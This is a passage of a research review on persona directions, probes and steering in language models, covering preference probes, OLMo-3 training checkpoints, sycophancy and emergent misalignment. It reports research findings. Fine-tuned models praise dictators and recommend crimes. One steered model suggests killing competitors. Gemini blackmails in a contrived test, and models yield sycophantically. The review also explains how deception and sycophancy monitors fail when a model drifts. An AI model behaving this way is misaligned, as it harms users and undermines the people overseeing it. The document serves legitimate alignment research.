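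When a user questioned his claim about the ether, the fine-tuned Darwin also backed down, saying that he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. Gemma's readings in the chakras conversation changed much more. The studies differ in their models, probes and kinds of statement, so the reason isn't clear. Perhaps claims about a model's own nature change more easily than claims about physics. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probe may track how plausible or coherent a statement is, which would make it a poor measure of belief.

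### Trait directions extracted under other personas

A more direct test for character traits is to extract the direction again in the new context and compare it with the original. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, did this for traits such as assertiveness. Researchers usually extract these directions while the model is acting as its default Assistant. In this study, they first prompted the model to take on other personas, and the direction for the same trait differed materially between personas. The differences were consistent across traits and personas.

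Differences between directions went along with differences in how steering changed behaviour and how well probes worked. The study concludes that probes and steering may become less effective as a model moves away from the Assistant persona. If so, monitoring would be least reliable when a model has drifted, which is when developers most need it.

Steering along the old direction could lose strength if it only partly aligns with the direction measured in the new context. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a push of 10 units along the old direction moves the activation only 6 units along the new one. It also moves the activation 8 units at right angles to the new direction (since 6² + 8² = 10²), which may change something unrelated to the trait.

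When the standard recipe gives different directions for two personas, the difference may come at least partly from what the personas say rather than from how the model represents the behaviour. For example, an assertive pirate may threaten people, while an assertive librarian calmly repeats the rules. Some of the difference may also be noise. Yoo and colleagues estimated this noise for the Assistant Axis by extracting it twice in the same language, and any comparison between personas needs a similar baseline.

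Probes can fail even when nobody asks the model to play a part. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) trained probes for deception and sycophancy on the activations of Llama 3.2 3B. A probe that worked on one dataset often did poorly on another meant to contain the same behaviour. Each activation contains thousands of numbers, so a probe can learn quirks of its dataset, such as question format.

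Mahadik and Skapars tried to prevent this by limiting the information the probes could use. For deception, they had the model play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower. They found the three main directions in which these personas differed and trained new probes only on the activations' positions along those directions. The new probes usually did better on unfamiliar datasets, though sometimes worse on the dataset they were trained on. An equivalent method worked for sycophancy. The test sets were small, some with only 22 to 40 examples.

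The five sycophancy datasets formed two clusters. Probes transferred well within a cluster and poorly between clusters, although the persona directions narrowed the gap. Sycophancy may therefore cover two patterns that the model represents separately. If so, a single direction would miss part of the trait even in the context where researchers extracted it. Mahadik and Skapars note that the way they built their directions might also explain the clusters.

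### A direction that follows the current persona's preferences

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a direction that kept some of its meaning when the persona changed. The researchers offered Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000 and recorded which task each model chose to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility for each task, which is higher for tasks the model tends to prefer. They trained a linear probe to predict the utilities from the activations at the end of the task prompt.

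The probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.867 in Gemma and 0.943 in Qwen. On topics left out of training, the correlations were 0.834 and 0.872. When a prompt told the model that it adored or hated cheese, the change in the probe's score for a cheese task correlated with the change in how often the model chose that task (r ≈ 0.95).

In a harder test, the researchers gave Gemma an evil persona named Damien Kross, who takes pleasure in suffering. They wrote a harmless version of each of 500 harmful requests and filled in an answer to every request. On average, the harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones with the default Assistant, but 1.15 points higher with Kross. The gap did not reverse for a probe trained on a separate text-embedding model that read the same conversations, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the result. The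 reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when measured after the answer. In Qwen, and in Gemma before the answer, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

The reversal also shows that the evil persona did more than add a fixed amount to every reading, since that would have left the gap between harmful and harmless requests at −4.52. *As X, Do Y* (2026) tested this kind of addition in Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 by measuring how a persona and a task each changed the activations on their own, then adding both changes to a baseline. Replacing the real activation at the last token of the prompt with this sum gave nearly the same next-step output. But when the researchers removed the persona text and relied on the sum to produce a longer answer, the substitution failed. A persona can therefore act like a simple shift at one token while its full effect depends on the rest of the context.

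Gilg and colleagues next measured the task choices of six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and Kross. They used the Assistant's probe to predict each persona's utilities. If the probe captured only the Assistant's preferences, it should predict a persona's utilities no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. The probe predicted better for all six. Kross's utilities correlated with the Assistant's at −0.146, but the probe's predictions for Kross correlated with his utilities at +0.243.

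The positive correlation is good evidence that the two personas share something, but a correlation of 0.243 accounts for only about 6 percent of the variance in Kross's utilities. Probes were also still strongly biased towards the persona they were trained on. When the researchers applied one prompted persona's probe to another persona, its predictions correlated at 0.43 with the active persona's preferences and at 0.67 with those of the persona it was trained on. Applying the mathematician's probe to the slacker may therefore reveal more about the mathematician's preferences than the slacker's. The abstract for the ICML version of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the preference representation as "largely shared across personas", but the revised paper claims only that some preference information transfers.

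The probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of just 0.09. This seems to contradict any sharing, but probes can give similar readings even if their directions are nearly at right angles. Suppose that activations vary independently along three axes, with a standard deviation of 10 along the first and 1 along each of the others. One probe has weights (0.3, 1, 0) and the other (0.3, 0, 1):

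cosine similarity = 0.3² / (0.3² + 1²) ≈ 0.08

correlation between readings = (0.3² × 10²) / (0.3² × 10² + 1²) = 0.90

The probes share only a small weight on the first axis, but the activations vary so much along it that it dominates both readings. Cosine similarity is therefore a better guide to the effect of steering along a direction than to how well two probes' readings agree.

Steering Gemma along the Assistant's direction changed which tasks it chose under every persona. The researchers added the direction to the activations on one task's tokens and subtracted it on the other's. At the strongest setting, the six prompted personas chose the first task about 95 percent of the time on average, and about 5 percent when the signs were reversed. Steering could even make Kross choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so the direction doesn't simply make the model follow its persona prompt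 more closely.

In open-ended conversation, the effect depended on the persona. Steering in the positive direction raised a judge's rating of how evil Kross sounded from 3.14 to 4.9, while the Assistant's rating stayed at about 1, the bottom of the scale. Removing the direction left 98 to 99 percent of Gemma's choices between tasks unchanged. The direction can control the model's preferences, but it is evidently not the only part of the model that encodes them.

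There were two clear failures in Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering hardly affected its choices, although Qwen's probe predicted choices better than Gemma's did. The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, partly on examples without a persona prompt, to build the character into the weights. The Assistant's probe then correlated with the sadist's preferences at −0.10, and the sadist's probe correlated with the Assistant's preferences at 0.05. Fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect, since in Llama-3.1-8B the standard model's probe beat the comparison based on utilities alone for all 11 fine-tuned characters, at least when the researchers picked the best layer for each.

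### Persona neurons in different situations

Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Personas*, used a less drastic test than changing a model's persona. They kept the requested trait the same and varied the topic of conversation. They studied individual neurons, which are units inside the second step of each layer, in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The models answered questions on 30 topics under opposing personality prompts, such as extraverted and introverted. The researchers counted a neuron as a persona neuron for a topic if its probability of being active differed by more than 10 percentage points between the two prompts.

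The neurons and their activity varied considerably with the topic. On a map of the main differences, the topics farthest apart within one Big Five trait were about as far apart as different traits were. Topics with similar meanings lay close together. A second analysis covered four topics with 1,200 questions each, and answers on the same topic clustered together. Wei and colleagues conclude that similar situations activate similar persona neurons, much as Mischel and Shoda theorized about people.

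That would be the internal counterpart of an if-then profile, but the subject matter alone could produce the same result. Questions about cooking presumably activate food-related neurons whatever the model's personality, and the maps used each neuron's overall activity, not just the difference in its activity between the two prompts. The clustering method is also given the group labels and looks for the directions that best separate the groups, so it tends to produce separate clusters.

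The benefits for steering are better evidence that the topic matters. Wei and colleagues built a method that adjusts the neurons from the topics most similar to a new question. It averaged 9.59 and 9.26 out of 10 on two benchmarks, compared with 9.43 and 9.09 for an earlier neuron-steering method. The gain was small, and on the first benchmark the new method did worse for agreeableness and conscientiousness.

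An if-then profile also has to be characteristic of one individual, which is why Shoda and his colleagues compared each child with the others at the camp. Researchers could likewise compare several fine-tuned versions of one model, because testing a single model can't show whether its pattern is distinctive or shared by every model. A version would have its own profile if, across two separate sets of questions, it were warmer than the others with grieving users and colder than the others with programmers.

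### A changed scale or a changed reading

Gilg and colleagues could tell a changed reading from a failed scale because they measured the models' choices again in each new context. When the prompt about cheese changed both the probe's scores and the choices, the reading had changed and the scale still worked. The near-zero correlations for the fine-tuned sadist are a failure of the scale. Probes that stop working on new datasets and trait directions that differ between personas are also failures of the scale, provided that the behaviour itself is comparable. The persona neurons can't yet be classed as either, because Wei and colleagues had no measure that separated personality from subject matter.

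The reversals in Gemma count against the direction as a measure of factuality, since its slope was negative for questions about chakras. The direction may still have tracked what the current speaker would affirm, because Gemma's answers changed as well. A result from Gilg and colleagues fits this interpretation. Their preference direction also separated true statements from false ones in Gemma, with true statements scoring 1.9 standard deviations higher. When a prompt told the model that it was a compulsive liar, false statements scored 1.84 standard deviations higher instead.

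Renaming a direction in this way is legitimate if the new name leads to correct predictions in contexts that weren't used to choose it. But the model's disposition depends on which persona is active as well as on that persona's preferences, and a direction that measures the preferences of whichever persona is active doesn't help predict which one the next conversation will bring out.

Researchers can make a scale more robust by building it in several contexts. When Gilg and colleagues spread 2,000 training tasks over four personas instead of one, the average correlation with the preferences of an unfamiliar persona rose from 0.49 to 0.71. But training on varied contexts doesn't make a scale reliable in every new one. Lampinen and colleagues' second factuality direction still reversed in the conversation about chakras, even though its training data included opposite day.

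## Persona directions traced through the training of OLMo-3

Training changes a model's weights, while switching to a new persona or topic does not, so a direction that survives training has passed a harder test of stability. Moskvoretskii and colleagues followed persona directions through the training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points in training. They used 17 pretraining checkpoints, the earliest after 4.2 billion tokens of text and the last after 6.1 trillion. They took eleven of these from the first 210 billion tokens, where they expected the most change.

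### Extracting a trait from an unfinished model

The four personas were evil (setting out to harm or manipulate people), sycophantic (telling people what they want to hear), impolite and humorous. Because an unfinished model can't follow instructions, the researchers described a character named Alex and had the model continue a sentence about him. For sycophancy, Alex dropped any opinion as soon as he sensed disagreement in one description and prided himself on honesty in the opposing one. In one of the sentences to continue, a friend asked Alex whether a business idea was brilliant.

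The researchers combined five pairs of descriptions with 20 unfinished sentences to make 100 prompts per persona, then filtered and averaged the continuations in the usual way. They tested each direction by steering the model while it finished 20 other sentences about Alex, without any description of his character, and measured how far steering raised the judge's trait rating on a scale from 0 to 100. For most traits, the steering vector was half as long as a typical activation.

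A push that large might change the text regardless of its direction, so the researchers also tried random directions, and directions computed from the same continuations after shuffling the labels for which ones showed the trait. Both controls had effects near zero, and the real directions raised the ratings three to ten times as much. The shuffled controls show that it matters how the continuations are split, but the two sets could still differ in something besides the trait, such as how dramatic the writing is.

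### When usable directions appear

The first two checkpoints yielded no directions, because the model's text was incoherent or didn't show the trait. At 12.6 billion tokens, the directions for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness raised the trait ratings by 9.7, 12.1 and 16.9 points. The paper's main finding is that usable persona directions form within 0.22 percent of pretraining. At 21 billion tokens, the unsteered model wrote that Alex would deal with business competitors by producing things nobody else could. With the evil direction added, it wrote that the only way to get rid of them was to kill them.

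The humorous direction emerged later. The first one, at 21 billion tokens, had no clear effect, and even the one from the end of pretraining raised the humour rating by only 5.3 points. The researchers suggest this is because evil is common and simple in online text, while humour takes more skill, but they also steered the model less strongly towards humour.

The directions may exist earlier in training than this, but the method can only find them once the model can write. The size of the effect is less certain than its presence. For sycophancy, the effect was 7 points at 210 billion tokens, 42 at 415 billion and 16 at the end of pretraining. Some of this variation is probably noise, because there were only 20 test sentences.

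### Early directions in the finished model

OLMo-3's post-training has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from pairs of answers, one of which is marked as better. The last stage rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The researchers added directions from pretraining to the finished model, OLMo-3 Instruct, and measured the rise in trait ratings:

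| Persona | Earliest direction | Direction at 3 trillion tokens | Direction at end of pretraining | Instruct model's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 0.09 | 4.79 | 11.30 | 19.36 |
| Sycophantic | 4.71 | 11.09 | 7.11 | 20.14 |
| Impolite | 0.79 | 6.31 | 9.61 | 20.60 |
| Humorous | 0.20 | 1.31 | 1.15 | 8.59 |

The paper's claim that very early directions still steer the finished model holds clearly only for sycophancy. The earliest evil direction had a statistically significant effect, but the rise of 0.09 points out of 100 was too small to notice. Impolite directions extracted before about the midpoint of pretraining had no significant effect on the finished model. The finished model's own directions worked much better than those from the end of pretraining, perhaps partly because traits are easier to extract from a model that follows instructions. For impoliteness, the last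 column also reflects a different layer and weaker steering.

Most of the drop in steering's effect came at the DPO stage. The evil direction from the end of pretraining raised the rating by 24.0 points after SFT, 12.6 after DPO and 11.3 in the finished model. For impoliteness, the figures were 20.0, 10.3 and 9.6.

An impolite direction extracted from the SFT model was an apparent exception. It raised that model's impoliteness rating by only 2.5 points, and the researchers concluded that SFT suppresses impoliteness because its example answers are polite. But the pretraining direction, applied more strongly and at another layer, raised the same model's rating by 20 points. The SFT model could evidently still be rude, so its own direction may have been a poor one. In all these comparisons, suppression means only that pushing the model along a direction has less effect.

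The researchers repeated the study on Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model with different training data. Its first public checkpoint comes after 210 billion tokens, 1.4 percent of pretraining, so it can't confirm an onset as early as OLMo-3's. Directions for evil and impoliteness already worked at that checkpoint, and one for sycophancy worked by 630 billion tokens. In the finished Apertus, the sycophancy and impoliteness directions from the end of pretraining raised ratings by 29.8 and 28.7 points, far more than in OLMo-3. Evil directions raised ratings by only 0 to 9 points, even though the researchers applied the earliest ones at twice the strength of the latest.

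### What a cosine similarity of 0.3 means

To see whether the directions themselves had changed, the researchers computed their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The earliest usable directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining (an angle of about 73 degrees). This similarity then rose steadily, and directions from neighbouring checkpoints were close, so the directions turned gradually.

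Two directions 73 degrees apart are more similar than chance would explain, because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always much closer to 90 degrees apart. If a random direction has length 1, the squares of its d entries add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d. Its cosine similarity with any fixed direction is then typically about 1/√d, as Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026) show in *Mathematics of Data Science*. With 4,096 numbers per token, a common width for models of this size, that is 1/64, or about 0.016. An angle of 73 degrees corresponds to a similarity of about 0.3, which is 19 times as large. By their bound, the probability of reaching 0.3 by chance is below 1 in 10⁵⁰.

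But a random direction is a weak baseline. Persona directions probably vary in far fewer dimensions than the model's full space, since Lu and colleagues needed at most 19 components to account for 70 percent of the variance between roles. In a space of 20 dimensions, the typical cosine similarity between random directions would be 0.22. Comparing the early evil direction with the final directions for other traits would be more informative. The researchers' map of all the directions shows the four traits separated from the start, which suggests that the early directions are already specific to their traits.

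The true similarity could also be higher than 0.3. Fewer continuations passed the filter early in training, so the early averages are noisier. This noise lowers the measured similarity because random noise in thousands of dimensions is nearly at right angles to any other direction. For example, if the early direction had a similarity of 0.6 with its noise-free version and the final one had 0.95 (both numbers are invented), a measured 0.3 would correspond to a true similarity of 0.3 / (0.6 × 0.95), or about 0.53. Extracting the direction twice from the same checkpoint would show the size of this effect.

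The choice of prompts changes a persona direction about as much as most of pretraining does. The researchers extracted three evil directions from one checkpoint, one each from descriptions of Alex, dialogues and short stories. The directions had pairwise similarities below 0.5, yet each steered the model. Some of the turning during pretraining probably also reflects a change in what the model writes. Cruelty for pleasure became more common in OLMo-3's evil continuations early in pretraining, and its sycophantic continuations became less evasive.

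### Why a partly aligned push can work

For a small push, there is one direction g in the activations along which the trait rating rises fastest. If v has length 1, then:

change in rating ≈ α × ‖g‖ × cos(v, g)

Neither the early nor the final persona direction has to coincide with g. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each other, g could lie halfway between them, about 36 degrees from each. Both would then have a similarity of 0.81 with g and steer equally well. Alternatively, g could be at right angles to the early direction. Steering along the early direction would then have no effect, while the final direction could still have a similarity of 0.95 with g.

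The results from the finished OLMo-3 are just as varied. If an early direction worked only through its component along the final direction, it should have about 30 percent of the final direction's effect, or 3.4 points for evil and 2.1 for sycophancy. The measured effects were 0.09 and 4.71. Ratings don't rise in proportion to steering strength, and a judge may detect no evil until the steering is strong enough. Still, the sycophancy result suggests that the rest of the early direction also contributed, so an early direction can steer well even if it differs from the later one.

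Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove a more general version of this point. They approximate the effect of steering on the model's output scores, one for each possible next token, as:

output with steering ≈ output without steering + α × J × v

The matrix J gives the change in each output score for a small change in each number of the activation. If J × v₀ = 0 for some direction v₀, then adding any multiple of v₀ to v doesn't change the effect of v. For example, if an activation has three numbers and the output ignores the third, adding (1, 0, 0) or (1, 0, 3) produces the same output, although the cosine similarity between these vectors is only 0.32. No test of the output could determine which of them is the direction for the trait.

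The proof assumes that the model's computations are smooth, that the prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the trait, and that steering can affect the output. It relies on a linear approximation for small pushes, so it doesn't strictly cover pushes half as long as an activation. It also requires directions that J maps to zero, which may not exist exactly because a model has many more output scores than an activation has numbers. J also changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect after one prompt may have an effect after another.

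Venkatesh and Kurapath argue that ignored directions are plentiful because Llama-3.1-8B's activations for 200 prompts varied appreciably in only about 60 of 4,096 dimensions. But 200 points can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so most of the space would appear unused in any model of that width. They also acknowledge that they didn't check whether the unused directions are the ones that J ignores.

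Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. Adding random vectors at right angles to the steering vector barely changed classifiers' ratings of traits such as formality, with average differences of 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But when the added vector was as long as the steering vector, it changed the output scores by 54 to 105 percent as much as steering had. The similar ratings are enough to undermine the inference that a successful steering vector is the only direction for its trait, because researchers who steer for a trait normally look only at the trait rating.

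Whether a direction carries over from pretraining also depends on what it represents. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* that the direction for truthfulness was nearly the same before and after post-training and worked in both versions of a model. The direction for refusing harmful requests changed, and its earlier version steered the post-trained models poorly.

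### The capacity to express a trait and the tendency to do so

Steering shows that a model can express a trait, as the persona selection model predicts it could after pretraining. Other researchers have also tracked, over the course of training, how much a model tends to flatter without steering.

In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) measured sycophantic behaviour at 741 checkpoints of 30 models, including OLMo-3 7B and Apertus-8B. They showed each model a short moral story and wrote a verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. At the end of OLMo-3's first stage of pretraining, disagreement made the model change its verdict 24 percentage points more often than a neutral remark did. The difference was 59 points 2,000 training steps later, after data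 containing instructions was added. In Apertus, the difference was 10 points at the end of pretraining and 27 after supervised fine-tuning.

A sycophancy direction had worked in both models long before these jumps. One would expect this gap if a model can represent flattery well before it tends to flatter, although giving way on a moral verdict isn't quite the same as writing about a flatterer named Alex.

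In most of the 30 models, yielding was present before post-training. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) concluded nearly the opposite in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They added misleading cues, such as a user's wrong suggestion, to multiple-choice questions. Before post-training, four of the five models switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 4 percent as often as their finished versions did. In these four models, the directions for giving in to cues also had a cosine similarity of only 0.04 to 0.10 between the two versions. The tests may explain part of the disagreement, because Gupta and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly by itself, whereas Huang and Cai supplied a verdict that the model may never have favoured.

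Pretraining can also leave differences that hardly show in behaviour until after post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes models that learned a persona with chosen values from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, they scored 2.8 points lower than ordinary models on a measure of misaligned answers. After both had the same post-training, the gap was 18.2 points.

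Post-training also largely determines which questions a model changes its answer on when a user disagrees. Huang and Cai compared models that different developers had built from Llama-3.1 8B. In one story, the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When a user disagreed with the model's verdict, the probability that Hermes-3 would change it rose from 12 to 94 percent, but for Meta's Instruct model it rose only from 49 to 60 percent. Such patterns repeated when they reversed the order of the answer options, so each model had something like an if-then profile of its own. The behaviour of the shared base model predicted little of these profiles.

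## Fine-tuning that changes a model's character

OLMo-3's persona directions formed over trillions of tokens of training, but further training on a few thousand examples can noticeably change how a finished model behaves. Unlike a prompt, this training changes the weights, so its effects carry over into every later conversation. It could change the model's position along an existing persona direction or the direction itself.

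### Broad misbehaviour from a narrow fault

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators and recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, which suggests that the intent behind the answers matters more than the code.

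A judge model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports misalignment rates of 20 percent on eight selected questions and 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance. Even the misaligned model therefore answered most questions acceptably. In Fleeson's terms, the distribution of the model's states had shifted but still mostly overlapped with the old one.

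*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than absurdly wrong advice. The kind of misbehaviour also depended on the training data, which a single misalignment score would not show. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice.

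### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder they had trained on text from GPT-4o's pretraining data. It split the activations into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. They ran 44 test questions through the original and fine-tuned models, selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen, and steered the original model along each one. Ten of these features had the strongest effect on misalignment.

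The most effective of the ten features responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Steering GPT-4o along it produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models the other way suppressed their misbehaviour. Its activity rose more in every misaligned model in the comparison than in any aligned one. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm.

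The autoencoder learned these directions without seeing any of the fine-tuned models, and they worked both before and after fine-tuning. In this case, fine-tuning seems to have moved the model along the directions more than it changed the directions themselves. This isn't always true. The preference probe that Gilg and colleagues trained on Qwen's Assistant failed after they fine-tuned the model to be sadistic.

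A model's position along a persona direction can also change before its behaviour does. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, toxic persona activity rose clearly at 5 percent bad data, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared at 25 percent bad data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The feature may therefore give developers an early warning, but raised activity doesn't mean a model already misbehaves at a measurable rate.

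### Do different fine-tunes change the same thing?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that separately fine-tuned models share a direction for misalignment. If each narrow dataset produced its own kind of misalignment, a direction found in one model would be of little use in another. Nadaf tested the claim on three published versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The shifts in their activations scored 0.90 on a similarity index, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes to the weights.

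*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) found a similar overlap in the parts of the model that carry the effect. It ranked the attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, in three fine-tuned versions of the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Three of the top five heads were the same in every version. Activations from these heads in one version could partly replace those in another.

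The shared direction may not be the one researchers get by asking a model to act evil. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Delta-Crosscoder*, using Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They trained a single dictionary of features on the original and fine-tuned models together, with extra weight on whatever differed between them. One feature controlled the misalignment, and steering the original model along it made that model misbehave too. But the feature's cosine similarity with a toxic persona direction was only 0.171, compared with values of nearly 0.4 in earlier work.

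This similarity is low but probably not accidental. Activations in this model have 3,584 entries, so the best match among 17,920 random directions would typically be about 0.07. The feature that controlled misalignment was also the closest of all 17,920 to the evil direction, which would be unlikely if the two were unrelated. However, the feature was just as similar, at 0.175, to a direction for a refusing persona, so it isn't simply the evil direction found by another method.

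Kassem and colleagues suggest that their feature combines several kinds of misbehaviour that earlier work separated, which would explain the low figure. However, they report this comparison for only one fine-tuned model. An auditor who measured only the standard evil direction could miss much of what this fine-tuning changed.

### Removing the persona during training

Nadaf compares two explanations of why a narrow fault spreads. The first, which resembles the persona selection model, is that bad answers are evidence about the character who gives them, and the model becomes more like that character everywhere. The second is that the weight changes which help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour.

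To test them, Nadaf first looked for the character in a model that nobody had fine-tuned to misbehave. He ran the same answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the answer was identical, the difference in its activations reflected only who the model had been told was speaking. The standard recipe lacks this control. Directions from four unrelated areas overlapped at 0.513 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

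He then fine-tuned the model while removing these directions from its activations at every step. For a single direction v of length 1, the operation is:

h′ = h − (h · v)v

If h is (2, 1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the position is 2 and the result is (0.8, −0.6), which has a position of 0. Nadaf also added the directions to the original model without any fine-tuning. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

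| Treatment | Misaligned answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 27.7 |
| Fine-tuning with persona directions removed | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning with random directions removed | 27.5 |
| No fine-tuning, persona directions added strongly | 45.4 |

These results favour the first explanation, because directions that existed before the fine-tuning could be used both to prevent the misalignment and to produce it. But removing these directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour it was supposed to learn. Removing them may therefore have eliminated the model's ability to represent any bad character rather than its tendency to become one.

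Another result challenges the idea that intent makes the difference. When Nadaf trained his own models on insecure code, they gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time. Those trained on the educational version did so 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time, the reverse of what Betley and colleagues had found. A more sensitive measure, based on the first training step, showed a larger effect from the insecure version, but the difference was only about 7 percent of the effect that both datasets shared.

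The timing of removal also matters. When Nadaf removed the same directions from a model that was already misaligned, its misbehaviour fell by only 36 percent. The trained model may have other ways to produce such answers. Steering isn't a safe substitute for removal. Nadaf reports that when Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning, misalignment rose from 24 to 51 percent. They think the model learned to compensate for the steering.

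### How easily further training reverses the change

Wang and colleagues trained a GPT-4o model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. After 35 steps of four examples each, the rate of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1 percent, which was one ambiguous case. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well, reducing the rate to 0.5 percent, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

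The persona selection model could explain this speed. If each good answer is just 1.05 times as likely to come from the ordinary Assistant as from the toxic persona, 140 examples multiply the odds in favour of the Assistant by 1.05¹⁴⁰, or more than 900. Real training isn't ideal inference from evidence, but the example shows how many weak hints could add up, even if they come from an unrelated subject.

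The reversal was less complete than the main score suggests. On a wider set of tests, all the misaligned behaviours became less common, but some had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice lost most of its broad misalignment, but it was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Editing the weights directly has been less successful. Nadaf tried to remove the persona directions from a misaligned model's weights, but adding them to its activations brought the misbehaviour back as strongly as before. When he extracted the directions again, about 97 percent of what he found lay in the space he had tried to clear. A prompt that made bad behaviour seem expected also moved the edited model back towards misaligned answers.

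It would be surprising if 35 short lessons reversed a person's character, but psychologists' evidence for stable traits doesn't show whether traits would resist such training. Fleeson found steady weekly averages in people living ordinary lives. A model that nobody retrains is at least as stable in this sense, since its weights don't change. Fine-tuning adjusts those weights specifically to make certain answers more likely, which no teacher or therapist can do to a brain. Emergent misalignment seems to be a disposition that can last indefinitely if left alone but is still easy to change.

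### Training a character on purpose

Developers also use fine-tuning to give a model a chosen character. One method, Open Character Training, starts with a constitution, a short description of the intended character. For direct preference optimization, a teacher model that follows the constitution writes the preferred answers, and the model in training writes the rejected ones. Developers then train the model on its own reflections and on conversations with itself.

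Sun, Baek and Kim (2025), in *Personality Vector*, turned the result of such training into something they could add to other models. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 dialogues for a high or low level of each Big Five trait, then subtracted the original weights:

personality vector = weights after training − weights before training

new weights = original weights + α × personality vector

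A personality vector has one entry for each of the model's roughly eight billion weights, whereas a persona direction has one for each number in an activation. If training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.53, its entry is 0.03, and adding the vector scaled by α = 2 to the original weights changes that weight to 0.56. The change is permanent, so no steering is needed during a conversation.

Sun and colleagues asked the merged models interview questions based on a standard personality questionnaire, and another model scored the answers from 1 to 5. The score for a trait rose steadily with α, with a correlation above 0.9. Agreeableness could range from 1.1 to 4.9, while the original model scored 4.24. The vectors also transferred to other models derived from the same Llama model, including a Korean one and one that interprets images.

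Researchers have also trained small add-on sets of weights, called adapters, for the Big Five with a version of Open Character Training. They could strengthen, reverse and combine the traits by scaling and adding the adapters, but each adapter also changed traits it wasn't meant to affect. A control adapter, trained on instructions to leave all five traits alone, changed how often the model wrongly apologised after a user objected, by almost as much as the adapter for high agreeableness did. The training procedure itself evidently changed the model's behaviour, so any test of a trained trait needs to separate the procedure's effect from the trait's.

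Such side effects are hard to predict. *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover* (megasilverfist, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies and measured the effect on all the others. They invited people to predict the results. The best set of predictions, which was based on human psychology, had a rank correlation of only 0.30 with the measured effects, out of a possible 0.85, when blank predictions were counted as zero. A set called PersonaAxes tied for last at 0.19.

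Training data can also pass on a trait that is not visible in it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied unwanted habits in Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test. A teacher model wrote the answers in the training data. For some small sets of prompts, the habits remained when the prompts were dropped from the data but disappeared when a different teacher answered the same prompts. Developers who filter out every visibly bad answer may therefore still train the teacher's habits into the new model.

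### Does trained character hold better than prompted character?

A system prompt is part of the context, where later text can outweigh it, while fine-tuning changes the weights that process all the text. Trained character should therefore last longer within a conversation. The researchers who trained the Big Five adapters tested this by lowering openness in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tracking it over 15 turns. With a system prompt, openness fell at first but drifted back to its usual level. With an adapter, it stayed low throughout. The test included only 20 conversations per method, and the researchers had not matched the methods for strength, so a stronger prompt might have lasted longer.

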